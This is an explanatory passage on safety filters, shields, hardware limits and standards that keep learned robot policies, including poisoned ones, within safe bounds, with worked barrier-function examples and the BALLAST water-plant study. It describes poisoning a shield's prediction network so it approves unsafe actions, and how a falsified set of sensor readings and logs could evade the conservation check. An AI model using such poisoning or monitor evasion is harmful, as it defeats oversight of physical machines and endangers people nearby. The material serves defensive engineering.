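Enforcing a constraint only after training can worsen a network's outputs. In the three-dimensional planning task, researchers trained a network without the limits and then projected its outputs onto the permitted set. The resulting plans had an objective value, where lower is better, eight times that of the best possible plans. Adding a suitable penalty during training reduced this ratio to 1.04, and training with RAYEN reduced it to 1.01. Users could therefore ask the supplier to train with the limits and still enforce them independently.

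### Predicting whether the next state is safe

A command can be harmless in one state and dangerous in another. Driving forward is safe in an open room but not half a metre from a wall. A safety filter accounts for this by predicting where a command will lead.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. The filter permits a command only if

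$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, $h$ never drops below its starting value times $e^{-\alpha t}$, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one. The filter leaves the policy's command alone if it meets the condition and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does:

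$$u_{\text{applied}} = \arg\min_{u'}\ \|u'-u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u') + \alpha h(x) \ge 0$$

A motor changes a robot's speed first and its position only later, so position limits need a version of the condition that includes acceleration. Muraccioli and colleagues use one that, in its simplest form, is

$$\ddot h + \lambda \dot h + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\,h \ge 0$$

Consider a robot that drives straight towards a wall. Let $h$ be its distance $d$ from a line just in front of the wall, $v$ its speed towards the line and $a$ its acceleration in the same direction. Then $\dot h = -v$ and $\ddot h = -a$, and the condition becomes

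$$a \ \le\ \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\,d - \lambda v$$

With $\lambda = 4$, this is $a \le 4d - 4v$. At 2 metres from the line and a speed of 1 metre per second, the robot may accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared. At 1 metre and the same speed, it must not accelerate. The table shows the motion from that point if a poisoned policy keeps commanding full acceleration and the filter always applies the largest value allowed.

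| Time (s) | Distance to line (m) | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration applied (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.41 | −0.54 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.15 |

The robot slows down and never crosses the line, although the policy never asked it to brake.

The calculation assumes that the filter receives the correct distance from the start. Suppose the sensor first detects the wall when the line is 0.2 metres away, and the robot can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop, so no command can keep it behind the line. According to *Physical AI*, a filter needs fresh measurements with known error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

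Some filters switch controllers instead of adjusting each command. They let the policy control the machine while it is well inside the region from which it can recover, then switch to a simpler, trusted controller at the edge. For the unstable machine described earlier, switching just before the error reached 5 would be in time, but an alarm triggered by motor saturation would come too late.

### Safety filters on two robots

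Muraccioli and colleagues put a barrier-function filter around policies for two robots, with limits on torque, joint speed, joint angle and self-collision. The filter eliminated all violations both in simulation and on a real Kinova Gen3, an arm with seven joints.

The other robot was a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. Its policy had been trained to respect the limits with CaT, which turns violations into lost rewards, but the real robot still broke a limit 10.04 times a second. The filter reduced this to 0.80 times a second, which is still too often if a single overload could break the part that a limit protects.

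Errors in the model probably explain most of the difference between the robots. The H1 has no force sensors in its feet, so the filter estimated the ground forces from the torque at the knees, and this estimate lags when a foot lands. If the error in predicted acceleration never exceeds $\delta$, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\lambda}$$

With an error of 5 radians per second squared and $\lambda$ at 10, the excess could reach 0.5 radians per second. Engineers can compensate by lowering the filter's limit by that amount, provided they know the maximum error. If the optimisation has no solution, the bound no longer applies.

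The filter sometimes improved the robot's performance too. At high commanded walking speeds, the filtered H1 walked for longer because it triggered fewer automatic shutdowns.

Computation speed is another constraint. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) note that solving an optimisation problem at every step is difficult at very high control rates, and derive a direct formula to use instead.

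Moving obstacles make the measurements harder. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes such a filter as "only as current as its hazard estimate". If a person walks at 1.5 metres per second and the estimate is 0.2 seconds old, they are 30 centimetres from where the filter places them.

### A shield in a water-treatment plant

A shield is a filter that accepts or rejects each action of a learning agent. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) tested one on an emulated version of SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. The agent decided when and how to reshuffle the plant's network addresses, which makes the plant harder for an intruder to map. It did not control pumps or valves, but a badly timed reshuffle can still disturb the physical process by delaying a control message and leaving a valve in the wrong position.

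Before each reshuffle, a neural network predicted the water levels and acidity over the next ten steps. If the prediction came too close to an alarm limit, the shield rejected the action and kept the existing addresses. The required margin from each limit allowed for the network's errors. One tank's alarms were at 500 and 800 millimetres, and the shield accepted only predictions between about 541 and 759.

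BALLAST recorded no safety violations in 50 half-hour runs, though the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, or about one run in 17. RL-MTD, a learning agent without a shield, had five violations in total, all in acidity. During training, an agent without the shield caused up to 12 violations per episode at first and two or three later, while the shielded agent caused none.

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues also considered an attacker who poisons up to 10% of the records used to retrain the shield's prediction network. Without a further defence, the shield approved an unsafe action in 78.5% of trials. The researchers added a check based on the conservation of water:

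$$r = \left|\,\frac{dV}{dt} - q_{\text{in}} + q_{\text{out}}\,\right|$$

where $V$ is the volume in a tank and $q$ the flow in or out. If 2.5 cubic metres an hour flow in and 1.8 flow out, the volume should rise by 0.7 an hour. If the sensors show no change, $r$ is 0.7, twice the alarm threshold of 0.35. Together with a second rule, which looks for a sudden gap between prediction and measurement, this reduced the attacker's success to 12.1%. The paper attributes both figures to 100 trials, which could only give whole percentages, so it is unclear how the researchers calculated them.

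The check is useful because it does not depend on learned data. It would still miss an attacker who falsified the sensor readings and command logs together so that the flows added up. The design also assumes that the attacker can't change the controller's code or the approved copy of the prediction network. A shield that learns from data can be poisoned much like the policy it supervises, so engineers have to protect its training as well.

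### False interventions and lost performance

Every filter sometimes blocks a command that would have been safe. BALLAST's shield rejected about 10% of the trained agent's actions. Partly as a result, an intruder's probes found a live address 14.8% of the time, compared with 12.4% with RL-MTD.

The braking example shows where such interventions come from. With $\lambda$ at 4, the filter forbids further acceleration 1 metre from the line, although a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared could stop in 0.25 metres. Raising $\lambda$ to 8 moves that point to 0.5 metres from the line, but the robot must then brake at up to 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 0.74. This leaves less room for a wet floor, a heavy load or a late measurement. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) examines how the safety margin and the choice of fallback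 affect the balance between safety and usefulness in a filter around a fixed robot-arm policy.

Blocking a command can also cause harm. If a filter cuts a walking robot's knee torque mid-step, it may protect the motor but make the robot fall. A poisoned policy could constantly issue commands that exceed the limits, leaving the machine safe but useless. Operators would at least have a record of the interventions, and a sudden increase in them would be a reason to take the policy out of service.

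### Current limits and stops

Hardware limits depend on less software. A motor driver that caps the current also caps the torque. If a motor produces 0.1 newton-metres per ampere, a cap of 20 amperes limits it to 2 newton-metres, or about 20 newton-metres at a joint driven through a 10:1 gear. A poisoned policy cannot change the cap, because it outputs only movement commands. Malicious software on the robot's computer might be able to, if the driver accepts new settings over the connection that carries those commands.

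Fuses protect wiring and connectors, but most react too slowly to save a gear, and a blown fuse cuts the power. A mechanical stop blocks a joint from turning too far and needs no sensors or software, although hitting it still loads the gears.

An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the problem and pressing a button. If that takes a second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second has already travelled a metre. A protective stop triggers automatically, for example when a person crosses a light beam. Some stops cut the power. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, describes others that keep the motors powered while the system checks that the robot stays still. Any movement then triggers an immediate stop.

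Stopping is safe only if the machine has a safe state to stop in. An industrial arm with brakes can hold its position without power, but a humanoid that loses power in the middle of a step will fall.

### Harm within the limits

A torque limit can keep a motor from overloading its gearbox, but it does not stop a robot from driving into someone at a permitted speed. An 80-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has 90 joules of kinetic energy, regardless of how much torque its motors used to reach that speed. The documented attacks on physical robots mostly used commands within the normal range. The TurtleBot3's top speed, 0.22 metres per second, was below the 0.25 metres per second that safety standards use as a reduced speed for industrial robots.

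Preventing collisions takes limits on where the robot can go and how close it can get to people, and those need sensors that detect people reliably. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as someone approaches and stops before contact. A simplified calculation of the distance required is

$$S = v_p\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + d_s$$

where $v_p$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the reaction time, $t_s$ the stopping time and $d_s$ the robot's stopping distance. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.4, the distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres. The attacker's policy plays no part in this calculation as long as an independent system measures the distance and can stop the robot.

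Other harms are harder to express as limits. The industrial arms that dropped a screw or a piece of wire broke no rule about speed, force or position. An engineer could forbid the gripper from opening outside the drop-off area, but would have to think of that rule in advance.

### What robot safety standards require

ISO revised ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). The standard covers emergency, protective and normal stops, speed monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. It also covers mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic ways to limit motion. The new edition adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

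It also divides robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that a Class I robot must meet all three of these limits:

| Property | Class I limit |
|---|---|
| Moving mass of the arm | 10 kg |
| Maximum speed of the tool | 250 mm/s |
| Maximum force | 50 N |

The limits apply to what the robot can physically do without its safety functions. A faster robot whose software holds it to 250 millimetres per second does not qualify. This distinction is very useful for protecting against poisoning, because no policy can make the machine exceed its physical capability. At the limits for mass and speed, the arm has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, and a force of 50 newtons is below the pain threshold. A sharp tool could still make such a robot dangerous.

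All other industrial robots are in Class II, which the consultancy IBF Solutions expects to include the vast majority. They depend on safety functions that must meet the standard's reliability requirements. One option that Ferraro and colleagues describe requires a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one failure in about 258 years of continuous operation. This figure covers equipment faults, so it does not measure how well a safety function would withstand deliberate tampering.

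OSHA, whose manual refers to the previous edition, gives a maximum speed of 250 millimetres per second when a worker manually controls a robot from inside its safeguarded area. Where contact with people is expected in normal operation, the forces and pressures must be too low to injure anyone. OSHA also says that a speed relied on for safety needs its own monitoring function. A speed setting inside a learned policy would not meet that requirement.

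The second part of the standard, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for complete installations, including separation distances and contact limits. ISO does not use the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely share a space with a robot depends on the tool, the workpiece and the layout as well as the robot. Both parts apply to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so they do not cover a humanoid in a home or a delivery robot on a pavement.
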